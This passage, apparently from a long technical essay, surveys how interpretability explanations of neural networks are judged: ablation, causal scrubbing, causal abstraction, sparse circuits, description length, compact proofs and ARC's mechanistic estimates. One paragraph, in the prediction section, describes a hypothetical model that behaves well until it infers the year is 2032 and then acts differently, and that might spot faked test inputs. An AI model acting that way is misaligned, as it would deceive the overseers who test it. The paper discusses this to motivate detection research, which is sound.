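All these scores depend on what researchers substitute for the activations they remove. Suppose a component outside the circuit has an activation of about 5 on every sentence in which someone gives something to someone, but averages 1 over the model's training data. Its activation carries no information about who gets the drink, but a later component works only if it receives a number close to 5.

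With *zero ablation*, researchers replace the 5 with 0. The circuit fails, but they learn little from the failure, because zero is an arbitrary number that the later component may never receive in normal operation. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

If they use the average over the task instead, the 5 stays where it is and the circuit passes. This test is lenient because the average supplies everything the test sentences have in common, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it. Wang and colleagues used a version of this test. They averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removed the information about repetition but kept the grammar.

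When researchers use the average over all training text, they set the component's output to 1, and the circuit fails until they add the component to it. This test is more demanding than one using the task average because the circuit must include whatever parts of the model identify the kind of sentence. It is also better for predicting how the model will behave on other kinds of text, where researchers won't be setting the component's output to 5.

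A component's average activation can be a value it never takes. For example, a component that is always −1 or 1 can average 0. Researchers can avoid this by *resampling*, or using the component's activation on another input chosen at random.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) extended resampling to test what the parts do, as well as which parts matter. A researcher writes the hypothesis as a diagram of simple steps and assigns each step to a part of the network. An algorithm then swaps activations in every way that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true.

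One of Redwood's examples is a network that receives three numbers and should answer "true" if the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, a later part combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. For the input (5, 0, 7), to which the right answer is "true", the test could go like this:

1. Replace A's activation with the one it has on (8, 0, 4). The first number is greater than 3 in both inputs, so this should not matter.
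2. Replace B's activation with the one it has on (1, 2, 9). The second number is not greater than 3 in either input.
3. Replace C's activation with the one it has on any input at all.
4. Run the rest of the network and see whether it still answers "true".

If the hypothesis is right, the network will answer "true". But suppose the roles of A and B are actually reversed. Then A carries information about the 0 in (8, 0, 4), B carries information about the 1 in (1, 2, 9), and the network wrongly answers "false". Circuit error would never reveal the mistake in the hypothesis, because both hypotheses pick out the same parts.

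Redwood scores a hypothesis by the network's *loss*, a measure of error, after many such swaps:

performance recovered = (loss with shuffled answers − loss after swaps) ÷ (loss with shuffled answers − normal loss)

A perfect hypothesis recovers 100%. Redwood tested a hypothesis about a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. The hypothesis named three heads that pass on the results of two checks. It recovered 88% when Redwood added details of how the model performs the first check, 84% with details of the second instead, and 72% with both. The score fell because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so a vague account can outscore a detailed one. In another small model, Redwood studied *induction*, which is predicting that B will follow A because it did so earlier in the text. The standard account recovered only 35%, but this rose to 86% after the researchers added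 several more paths for the information.

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data, such as proper nesting and equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in Li and colleagues' training strings. A hypothesis can also score too well if it leaves out parts that suppress a behaviour, like the negative name movers.

The researchers came to doubt what their percentages meant. One of them wrote a few months later that the induction and bracket explanations might be good enough for safety work or might be too incomplete to be useful. Buck Shlegeris, another coauthor, later said the work's main contribution was its negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research. He thinks explanations do badly on the test because they are bad explanations.

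### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing relies on swaps that should leave the output unchanged. Researchers can also make swaps that should change the output, and check whether it changes as expected. This is the idea behind *causal abstraction*, a relation between a simple algorithm and a network in which matching interventions on the two have matching effects.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test using a hypothetical network that always adds three numbers, x, y and z, correctly. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S₁ = x + y, keeps z separate, and then adds z to S₁. The researchers also need a guess about where this happens, for example that a group of neurons L₁ holds S₁.

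The guess comes with a mapping, τ, that translates activations into the algorithm's values. If the mapping is right, two routes lead to the same place. Starting from the network's activations for the inputs 4 and 5, a researcher can translate first and then add, or let the network compute first and then translate:

```
inputs 4 and 5  ------ algorithm adds ------>  S₁ = 9
      ^                                           ^
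      | τ                                         | τ
      |                                           |
input activations  -- network computes -->  activations at L₁
```

Mathematicians say that such a diagram *commutes*. As an equation, with h for the activations at the start, it is τ(network(h)) = algorithm(τ(h)).

The diagram could hold even if the network never used what is in L₁, so the researchers also intervene. In an *interchange intervention*, which is another name for patching, they do the following:

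1. Run the algorithm on (4, 5, 6) and record S₁, which is 9.
2. Run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace S₁ with the 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Do the same in the network, moving the activations at L₁ from the run on (4, 5, 6) to the run on (1, 2, 3).
4. Check whether the network also outputs 12.

If the network and the algorithm agree for every pair of inputs, and pass the same test for z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. *Interchange intervention accuracy* measures how close they come:

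interchange intervention accuracy = swaps after which network and algorithm agree ÷ swaps tested

One successful swap is weak evidence for the proposed circuit. A rival network could add the last two numbers first, so that L₁ holds y + z, and still get every sum right. After the swap above, it computes 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12, because each number in the second input is 3 larger than its counterpart in the first. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* uses (1, 3, 5) instead of (1, 2, 3), which distinguishes the two networks. The algorithm gives 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, and the rival gives 1 + 5 + 6 = 12.

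If each number is a whole number from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs. The rival agrees with the algorithm only when the first and third numbers change by the same amount between the two inputs, which is true of 67,000 pairs. It adds with 100% accuracy, but its interchange intervention accuracy is 6.7%.

The test is worse at showing when a step takes place. A third network might keep x and y in two separate neurons and add all three numbers at the end. If a researcher treats the two neurons together as L₁, every swap gives the predicted result and the score is perfect, although the network never computes x + y as a separate step. The score therefore depends heavily on which mappings researchers allow. Méloux and colleagues found small networks in which several incompatible algorithms all had perfect scores.

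Real networks seldom match an algorithm exactly. Geiger, Lu and their co-authors trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with many words like "every", "no" and "not". The network based on the language model BERT reached 88% accuracy, and interchange interventions showed that it partly followed a step-by-step logical procedure. The other reached 46% and showed no sign of the procedure. The researchers presented this as an answer to Lillicrap and Kording's pessimism about explaining networks, but a partial match is much less than the compact description Lillicrap and Kording wanted.

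*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents a later, more general theory in which ablation, patching and causal scrubbing are special cases. To compute a graded score, a researcher has to choose how to compare outcomes, which interventions to sample and how to combine the results. A score of 90% therefore supports predictions only about interventions and inputs like those in the sample.

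### Networks trained to have simple circuits

The indirect-object circuit was large and still incomplete. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried making the network itself simpler. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

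The researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it when everything else was replaced with its average over all the training text. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, *dense* models that predicted code equally well. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

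One circuit closes Python strings, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened them. It has 12 nodes (neurons or channels that carry one number) and nine connections. In an early layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another indicates whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

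Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and treats the list as nested inside another if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted two mistakes from this method. A very long nested list should dilute the average, so that the model closes it with one bracket instead of two. Stray open brackets in a comment should raise the average, so that the model closes a simple list with two. The full model made both mistakes, and dense models of similar ability also made the first. These predictions are better evidence than a low error on the original task because they follow from how the circuit works and concern inputs unlike those used to find it.

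Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and chose them because they looked simple. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ones.

The greatest limitation is that these are new models trained to be easy to explain, so a circuit found in one doesn't explain a model that already exists. As a first step towards explaining existing models, the researchers trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between them. They changed the "type of quotation mark" signal in a sparse model and transferred the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second task. These results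 show that the two models share some usable information, but not yet that they use the same circuit.

### A score of zero

The sparse circuits fail full causal scrubbing. Gao and colleagues report that swapping activations that should mean the same thing preserved performance in only some tasks. Resampling the supposedly irrelevant parts was also a much harder test than replacing them with averages. They defend averages by arguing that an unnatural value is more likely to lower a circuit's performance than to raise it. That is reasonable for a circuit that does well, but an average still removes variation that could disrupt the circuit in normal use.

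Leo Gao, the paper's first author, wrote in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that the strongest available measures give "a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques", so researchers have to use weaker ones. He still sees progress on the weaker measures. The 2022 circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. The new method explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, under a stricter form of ablation. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is awkward because the new models were built for the purpose. He also notes that researchers have little incentive to adopt harder tests, since their results will then look no more impressive than earlier ones. Shlegeris gave much the same reason for the neglect of causal scrubbing.

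Gao added that connections picked at random from a sparse model were generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team had isolated. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) later examined single weights in OpenAI's sparse model and others, and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. That makes it more plausible that researchers could explain a sparse model without first choosing a task. But describing each weight does not yet explain how the weights work together, and a circuit made of clearly described weights can still fail when researchers swap its activations.

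## Does an explanation have to be short?

Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each task, and Wang and colleagues checked theirs for unnecessary heads. Both teams assumed that, of two explanations that fit a network equally well, the shorter is better. Short explanations are easier to understand, because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. They also tend to predict better. A table of everything a network has done so far fits the record perfectly, but it can't be used to predict what the network will do with a new input. A short rule can fit a long record only by capturing some regularity in it, and regularities often continue.

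A short rule can still be the wrong one, though. For Li and colleagues' bracket networks, "count the brackets" is at least as short as "check the nesting", and both fit the familiar strings.

### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, goes further and argues that understanding something *is* having compressed information about it in a usable form. A student who has just crammed for a logic exam may have memorised a derivation of 20 or 30 steps. Wilkenfeld couldn't recite it, but he can rebuild it from some basic facts and rules he remembers. One of his fellow graduate students once memorised an entire proof for an exam, and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step.

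On Wilkenfeld's definition, one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. What counts as useful depends on the context. For example, the fonts in a logic textbook are in a sense information about logic, but they don't matter in a logic exam.

Zip files are an obvious objection here too. *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes* reports the researcher Jake Mendel's point that zipping a network's weights probably compresses them more than any interpretability technique does, yet the result doesn't feel like understanding. Wilkenfeld considers a similar case, in which someone shortens a proof by spotting a run of similar symbols and memorizes the rest. He replies that his account is about people, who could hardly ever reconstruct a proof that way, so the compression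 has to be of a kind that a person can use.

This reply deals with the zip file, but it makes shortness only part of what an explanation needs. Someone with a zipped network has to unpack the whole file and run the network to answer any question about its behaviour. An explanation should also reduce the work needed to answer such questions.

### Counting the bits

Wilkenfeld measures length by the *minimum description length* principle, which says to choose the explanation with the smallest total:

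total length = bits to state the explanation + bits to state what it leaves unexplained

Suppose a network outputs yes or no for whether each whole number from 1 to 1,000 is even, and gets ten of them wrong: the eight multiples of 125, plus 347 and 612. Someone wants to send a colleague all 1,000 answers. Listing them takes 1,000 bits, one for each answer. Identifying one number as an exception takes about 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Suppose also that, in a notation the two people have agreed on, "yes to even numbers" takes 40 bits, "but the opposite for multiples of 125" takes another 30, and the simplest rule that picks out 347 and 612 takes another 50.

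| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (list every answer) | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| "Yes to even numbers" | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| The same, plus the rule about 125 | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| The same, plus a rule for 347 and 612 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

The best explanation includes the rule about 125 because stating the rule takes fewer bits than it saves. It leaves 347 and 612 as unexplained exceptions because a rule covering them would take more bits than naming them. ARC does a similar calculation, which it calls surprise accounting, for its mechanistic estimates.

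### How many features should a dictionary have?

Researchers often train sparse autoencoders to use as few active features as possible. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that they should minimise description length instead. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend. The sender supplies the autoencoder's dictionary once and then, for each token, a message that names the active features and says how strong each one is. If L₀ features are active out of a dictionary of D, and each strength takes B bits, the message needs at most about

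L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits,

where log₂ D is the cost of naming one feature. A published autoencoder for GPT-2 has about 65 active features out of 25,000. With 7 bits for each strength, that makes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly would take 5,376.

The opposite extreme is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Each text activates only one feature, the sparsest possible description, but specifying which one takes about 2,000 bits. (The paper prints 13,993, which comes from multiplying the two terms in the formula instead of adding them.) The dictionary would also be impossibly large.

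The figure of 1,405 bits leaves out the dictionary and, more seriously, the autoencoder's error. The dictionary contains 25,000 × 768 numbers. At 7 bits each, that is about 134 million bits, which the savings offset after roughly 34,000 tokens. The autoencoder captures only 93% of the variation in the activations, and the message contains nothing about the remaining 7%. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison slightly unfair.

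Description length also helps researchers decide when a feature is worth adding. Suppose half of a network's inputs are red, half are round, and the two properties are unrelated. With the features "red" and "round", an average of one feature is active, and reporting both takes 2 bits. If a researcher replaces them with "red and round", "red only" and "round only", the dictionary looks sparser because the average number of active features falls to 0.75, but reporting the three features separately takes about 2.4 bits. The combined feature is worth having only if red things are usually round.

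Ayonrinde and colleagues compared equally accurate autoencoders on images of handwritten digits. The sparsest one's features resembled whole digits from the data, and the least sparse one's resembled small fragments. The autoencoder with the shortest description had features that resembled pen strokes, which could be reused in several digits.

They also require that a person be able to understand each feature without knowing which others are active. A zip file fails this condition because the meaning of a bit depends on the bits before it.

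### Dividing up the weights

A short description of a network's activations doesn't explain how its weights produce them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) therefore apply the same principle to the weights. They point out that a neuron-by-neuron account is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long. Their method, *parameter decomposition*, splits the weights into pieces that add up to the original. Each piece should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few as possible for any one input. For example, if one piece stores the fact that the sky is blue, ablating it should make no difference to inputs that don't involve that fact, even if the piece is spread over several layers.

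The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made it more practical, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a new version to a small language model with 67 million weights. Each piece of the decomposition detects one pattern in the input activations of a layer's weight matrix and writes one pattern into the output activations. The model uses about 10,000 pieces overall, but only about 205 at any one token.

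This is a short description of what the model does at one token, but not of the whole model. Judging by the matrix sizes, the 10,000 pieces contain between 15 million and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the matrices they replace. ARC, for one, is willing to accept explanations as large as the network.

A researcher could also meet the demand for few pieces per input by inventing one piece for each training example, chosen to give the right output for that example alone. The result would be a lookup table that doesn't explain how the network works. To prevent this, Bushnaq and colleagues require that removing the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged. During training, an algorithm searches for the combinations that change the output most.

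The decomposition only partly meets this standard. When the researchers kept only the pieces their method marked as important, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had reached that loss after about a tenth of its training. When they searched for damaging removals, those found in 20 steps changed the output moderately, but those found in 320 steps wrecked it. Bushnaq and colleagues think much more robustness is achievable, but they don't want complete robustness, because the description would then have to include parts that matter only in extremely rare combinations. In announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team called the approach "more-or-less ready" for use on models people care about, which seems optimistic given these results.

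Bushnaq and colleagues also admit that they want a short description of the computation, including what happens when the pieces interact inside neurons, but instead minimise the length of the description of the weights involved. They know of no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

### Addition on a clock face

The network that adds numbers as on a clock face shows how much a good explanation can compress. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out its method. In a version that Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied, the clock has 59 hours. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 59, so 40 and 30 make 11. The general method is as follows:

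1. Place each number on a circle. At frequency 12, for example, adding 1 to the number moves the point 12/59 of the way round.
2. Combine the points for a and b into a point for a + b.
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(k(a + b − c)), where k is 2π × 12/59. The right answer scores 1, the highest possible.

One frequency isn't enough to separate the right answer clearly from every wrong one. At frequency 12, the right answer scores 1, but an answer that is 5 too high scores 0.994, because five steps of 12/59 of a turn add up to almost exactly one full turn. The main network in the study by Yip and colleagues uses four frequencies: 12, 18, 21 and 22. If all four count equally, the right answer scores 4 in total and the answer that is 5 too high scores 0.85.

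The network represents each of the 59 numbers with 128 activations, so it needs 7,552 weights for this step alone. Four frequencies describe the pattern in nearly all of those weights. Nanda and colleagues' original networks used three to eight frequencies, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

This account did not explain how an MLP layer of 512 neurons carries out the second step, combining the numbers. Researchers knew only the layer's inputs and outputs. Yip and colleagues studied networks that use a slightly different algorithm from Nanda's. In these networks, the earlier layers average the two points. The average lies at half the angle needed, so the MLP layer has to double it. Other researchers had confirmed that it does so by testing all 3,481 possible pairs of numbers.

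Yip and colleagues found that each neuron computes the area of one rectangle under a curve. The sum of the rectangles approximates the area under the curve, which is exactly ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)). This is the score in step 3, apart from a constant factor. One formula therefore replaces a separate description of each neuron.

The approximation is off by only 3% to 5%. But when the researchers tried to prove its accuracy from the formula and the weights, without running the network on every pair, the best upper bound they could prove on the error was 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. They attribute the difference to errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancelling out, which they couldn't calculate efficiently. The pattern also held fully in only 100 of the 151 networks they trained, where every neuron had matching input and output frequencies.

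The length of an explanation depends on the terms available to state it. Networks that learn to multiply on a clock face seemed to use waves of every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that researchers had been describing these networks with the wrong waves. On a clock with seven hours, each number is replaced by its remainder after division by 7, and every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For instance, 3² is 9, which leaves 2, and 3³ is 27, which leaves 6. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore amounts to adding the exponents 2 and 3, and the result, 3⁵, leaves 5, just as 12 does. Once researchers relabel the numbers by their exponents, multiplication becomes addition and a few frequencies are enough to describe the network.

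Wilkenfeld says the choice of language hardly matters if the language is expressive enough and there is plenty of data. This is plausible if people can define new terms in the language, because a definition, such as that of an exponent, adds to the explanation's length only once. But researchers usually search with a fixed set of terms. If they fail to find a short explanation, they may just be missing the right term.

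### From explanations to proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures how much calculation it takes to get from an explanation of a network to a proof that the network reaches a certain accuracy. Without any understanding of the network, the only way to prove this is to run it on every input. A good explanation should make the proof shorter without weakening the guarantee much. Ayonrinde and Jaburi value this method because it tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

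The researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 (the *max-of-K* task, with K = 4). Each transformer has a single attention head and no MLP layers, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. The explanation is simple. The head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to any number as to the number one below it, and copies what it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

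Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies, which use this explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the range:

| What the proof checks | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 16.8 million sequences | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Only sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| The same, but treating all numbers well below the largest as if they were the worst of them | about 2 million | 70.2% |

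The proof in the middle row compares any sequence of four numbers with simpler sequences of the same length, which keep its largest and last numbers and fill the other places by repeating numbers from it. If the network is right on all of these, the way attention combines numbers guarantees that it is also right on the original. The shortest proof relies on the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size, which makes it safe to group small numbers together. This proof loses some accuracy because the finding is only approximately true.

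Some of the short proofs replace the whole table of attention scores with the single pattern "larger numbers get more attention". These proofs gave better guarantees for networks that followed the pattern more closely, even when the proofs were equally long. The relationship was loose, but it suggests that the guarantee partly measures how faithful the explanation is. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses the same idea to compare competing explanations of another family of small networks. The more complete explanation gave better guarantees from shorter proofs.

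A proof of this kind licenses a genuine prediction, because it covers sequences that nobody has run through the network. But the prediction is only about average accuracy when every sequence is equally likely, and it doesn't identify which sequences the network will get wrong.

### Why small errors add up

The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each close to a simple pattern with small leftovers that look like noise. Gross and colleagues tried to shorten their proofs by using the simple patterns and bounding the size of the leftovers. The actual errors stayed small when the matrices were multiplied, but the researchers didn't know why, so they had to allow for the worst combination of errors. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

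Suppose, as a simpler case, that 100 parts of a network each shift a score up or down by 0.01, and that the explanation leaves out the direction of each shift. If the directions are unrelated, the total shift will typically be about 0.1. But a proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives a total shift of 1.

The accuracy a proof can guarantee may depend heavily on how it handles what an explanation leaves out. One proof that simplified a minor part of the network guaranteed 63% accuracy when the researchers handled the omitted details carefully, and 0.0003% when they handled them crudely. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why small errors don't build up in a network. If so, short explanations of large networks may be accurate without anyone being able to prove it. The researchers suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens,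 as ARC does.

Later work has made the proofs easier to produce, but hasn't solved this problem. Gross and colleagues had to design their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof from any *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. On a 33-million-weight language model that writes simple stories, the method gave meaningful guarantees for single MLP layers, but not for the whole model. One source of error is that the proof treats the strongest feature at each neuron as if it were acting alone. In an ordinary crosscoder, that feature accounts for only 30% of the features' total effect on the neuron. Adding a penalty during training raised its share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy.

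Other researchers prove narrower claims. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that an observation about a model's attention on one input holds for all inputs within a small distance of it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses an automated solver to verify that a short symbolic explanation matches a circuit on every input in a stated range, or to find a counterexample. Proof-based methods still work only on small models, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes.

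### How precise is precise enough?

Dmitry Vaintrob raised the same objection at so many talks that Mendel named it "Dmitry's koan". Vaintrob states it in *Dmitry's Koan* (2025): "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision."

At one extreme, a simple table of which words tend to follow each short sequence of words accounts for almost all of the improvement in loss between an untrained network and a Llama model with 80 billion weights. Nobody would call the table an explanation of Llama. It predicts text worse than GPT-1, a much older and smaller model, because the last small reductions in loss account for most of the difference in quality. At the other extreme, a complete explanation would have to cover every chance event in training that affected the weights.

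Vaintrob doesn't think there is an obvious place to stop in between. Researchers could try to explain everything that helps the network on new text, which would exclude training examples it has merely memorised. But if fans have posted the same passage from an obscure story in a few dozen places online, a circuit that memorises the passage will help on new text too, and few people would want an explanation of a language model to include it.

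He suggests choosing a level of loss, finding an earlier stage of the network's training that had that loss, and checking whether the explanation holds for that weaker network. Researchers could then state how precise the explanation is. Bushnaq and colleagues would similarly like to rank the pieces of their decompositions by importance, so that a reader could choose between a short, rough description and a longer, more accurate one.

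If Vaintrob is right, no single threshold, such as recovering 90% of a network's performance, can separate networks that people understand from those they don't. A table of word sequences could pass such a threshold, and a much better explanation could still leave out the behaviour someone cares about. For ARC's trained ten-weight network, the explanation "it picks the smaller number" would pass almost any threshold and is enough for most purposes. But someone who has to know when the network will fail needs ARC's longer account of its mistakes.

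## Can understanding be measured by prediction?

ARC judges an explanation by how well someone can deduce the network's performance from it. In ARC's view, an explanation of a network trained for low loss amounts to a mechanistic estimate of that loss. For its small networks, ARC estimates accuracy instead, because it is closely related to loss. A mechanistic estimate can be bad. For example, someone who knows only that a network chooses between ten positions could estimate its accuracy at 10%, but this ignores almost everything about the network.

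ARC wants good estimates because some failures are too rare to turn up in tests. Hilton's talk on ARC's research, *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that behaves well until it infers from its input that the year is 2032, then behaves completely differently. Testers could change the dates on some news articles, but an intelligent model might detect other details that don't fit. Researchers who could find the part of the model that checks the year wouldn't need to make convincing fake articles.

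### Deduction and induction

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple case in which knowledge of structure helps. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If researchers can tell from the structure of the network that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the probabilities:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Measuring the three conditions separately takes roughly three million runs. Waiting for a catastrophe to turn up in random tests would take about 10¹⁸.

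The smaller number of runs is enough only if the three conditions are independent. If an overlooked feature triggered all three together on one input in a billion, catastrophes would be a billion times more common than estimated, and three million runs would probably not include such an input.

Sampling is inductive. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, a sampler infers that it nearly always outputs 1, without finding out why. A mechanistic estimate must be deductive. Suppose the network has about a million possible inputs, each a string of 20 bits, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. After the same hundred runs, a mechanistic estimator should raise its estimate only to about 0.0001, because it can't assume that the other inputs would give similar outputs. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC expects that a short explanation exists,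 but the estimator can't take this pattern into account until someone supplies that explanation.

In a 2026 personal overview of ARC's work, one of its researchers applies the same rule to every part of a network. If two neurons rise and fall together on a hundred samples, a mechanistic estimator may not assume they do so in general. By this rule, the activation patterns that Li and colleagues used to forecast their bracket networks' behaviour don't count as mechanistic evidence.

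Deduction here is looser than proof. The method in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* assumes that parts of a network are unrelated until someone points out a connection, whereas a proof has to allow for the worst combination of errors. Mathematicians reason the same way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, which nobody has proved. For the max-of-K network from the work on compact proofs, ARC's estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees did.

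Estimates of this kind can be wrong, and researchers have to revise them when they find more structure. For example, if A, B and C are each independently true half the time, then each bracket in the formula "(A and B) and (B and C)" is true a quarter of the time. Treating the brackets as unrelated gives an estimate of 1/16 for the whole formula, but the correct answer is 1/8 because B appears in both.

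### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling, given the right explanation, and calls this the *matching sampling principle*. Suppose we estimate E[M], the average output of a network M over random inputs, by running M on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the results. The expected squared error is then ε² × Var[M], where Var[M] is the variance of the outputs.

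The first version of the principle says that for every type of network there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation π, not much longer than the list of weights, such that for every ε:

1. the running time of G is at most a constant multiple of (1/ε²) × the time M takes to run once
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M])² ≤ ε² × Var[M]
3. G is mechanistic

For example, ε = 0.01 allows about as much computing time as 10,000 runs. If M outputs 1 when a classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong, and the classifier is right 95% of the time, the variance of M's output is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. G must then estimate the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

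ARC believes this because it thinks any large departure from a simple estimate must have a cause. Suppose a logical circuit with 100 input bits looks as if it should output 1 half the time, but does so 49% of the time. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. One possible cause is that parts of the circuit share inputs, like the two brackets above, and an explanation can include this fact. Another is that only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. That percentage has no deeper explanation, but G can check all 1,024 combinations once it is given the fact that only those ten bits matter.

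In the second case, G does only slightly better than sampling if it has time to check only half the combinations. ARC therefore conjectures only that G can match sampling in general. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, because they contain so much structure.

The first version has an obvious flaw. The explanation π can simply contain the answer, such as "95.3%", and G can copy it out. To prevent this, ARC splits the input into a *context* c and a remainder x. Someone fixes π first, then picks c at random, and G has to estimate the average output for that context. The second condition becomes:

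E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]]

Here E_c is the average over contexts, and E_x and Var_x are the average and variance over the rest of the input. For the network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, c could be the first five numbers and x the other five. The network's overall accuracy doesn't determine how often it succeeds for a particular first five, and a table of success rates for every possible first five would be far longer than π is allowed to be.

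The third condition, "mechanistic", still has no definition. This is a serious gap because ordinary sampling meets the other two conditions, at least on average, so the principle would be trivially true without the third. Hilton says ARC's researchers can classify most cases with some confidence, but they can't yet state a definition that would let other people check their classifications.

Even if the principle is true, people may be unable to find the good explanation that exists. ARC therefore has a second version in which an algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, using at most a fixed multiple of the training time. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing more than running it would. If someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, nobody could explain the finished network by studying it, so ARC's researchers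 think they may have to watch training as it happens.

### Surprise accounting

Matching sampling is the easier of ARC's two standards. For full understanding it uses *surprise accounting*, which resembles the description-length calculation for the network that recognises even numbers, but counts coincidences instead of the length of a message:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

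One bit of surprise is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Each half of the circuit processes all eight inputs, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

| Explanation | Bits to check it | Bits still surprising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
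| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR, which gives TRUE three-quarters of the time | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, wherever one half has AND, the other has OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation shows that one half always outputs the opposite of the other, so at least one of them must output TRUE. The pattern of NOT gates hardly lowers the total by itself, but this explanation depends on it.

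ARC says researchers fully understand a network when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Someone who tries 1,024 random networks and keeps the best has applied ten bits of optimisation, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. A ten-bit coincidence in that network needs no further explanation, because the search accounts for it. If the total surprise exceeds the bits of optimisation, the researchers have probably missed some structure. By this standard, even a lookup table can be a good explanation of a network that has memorised facts, provided no other explanation has less surprise.

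### Ten weights

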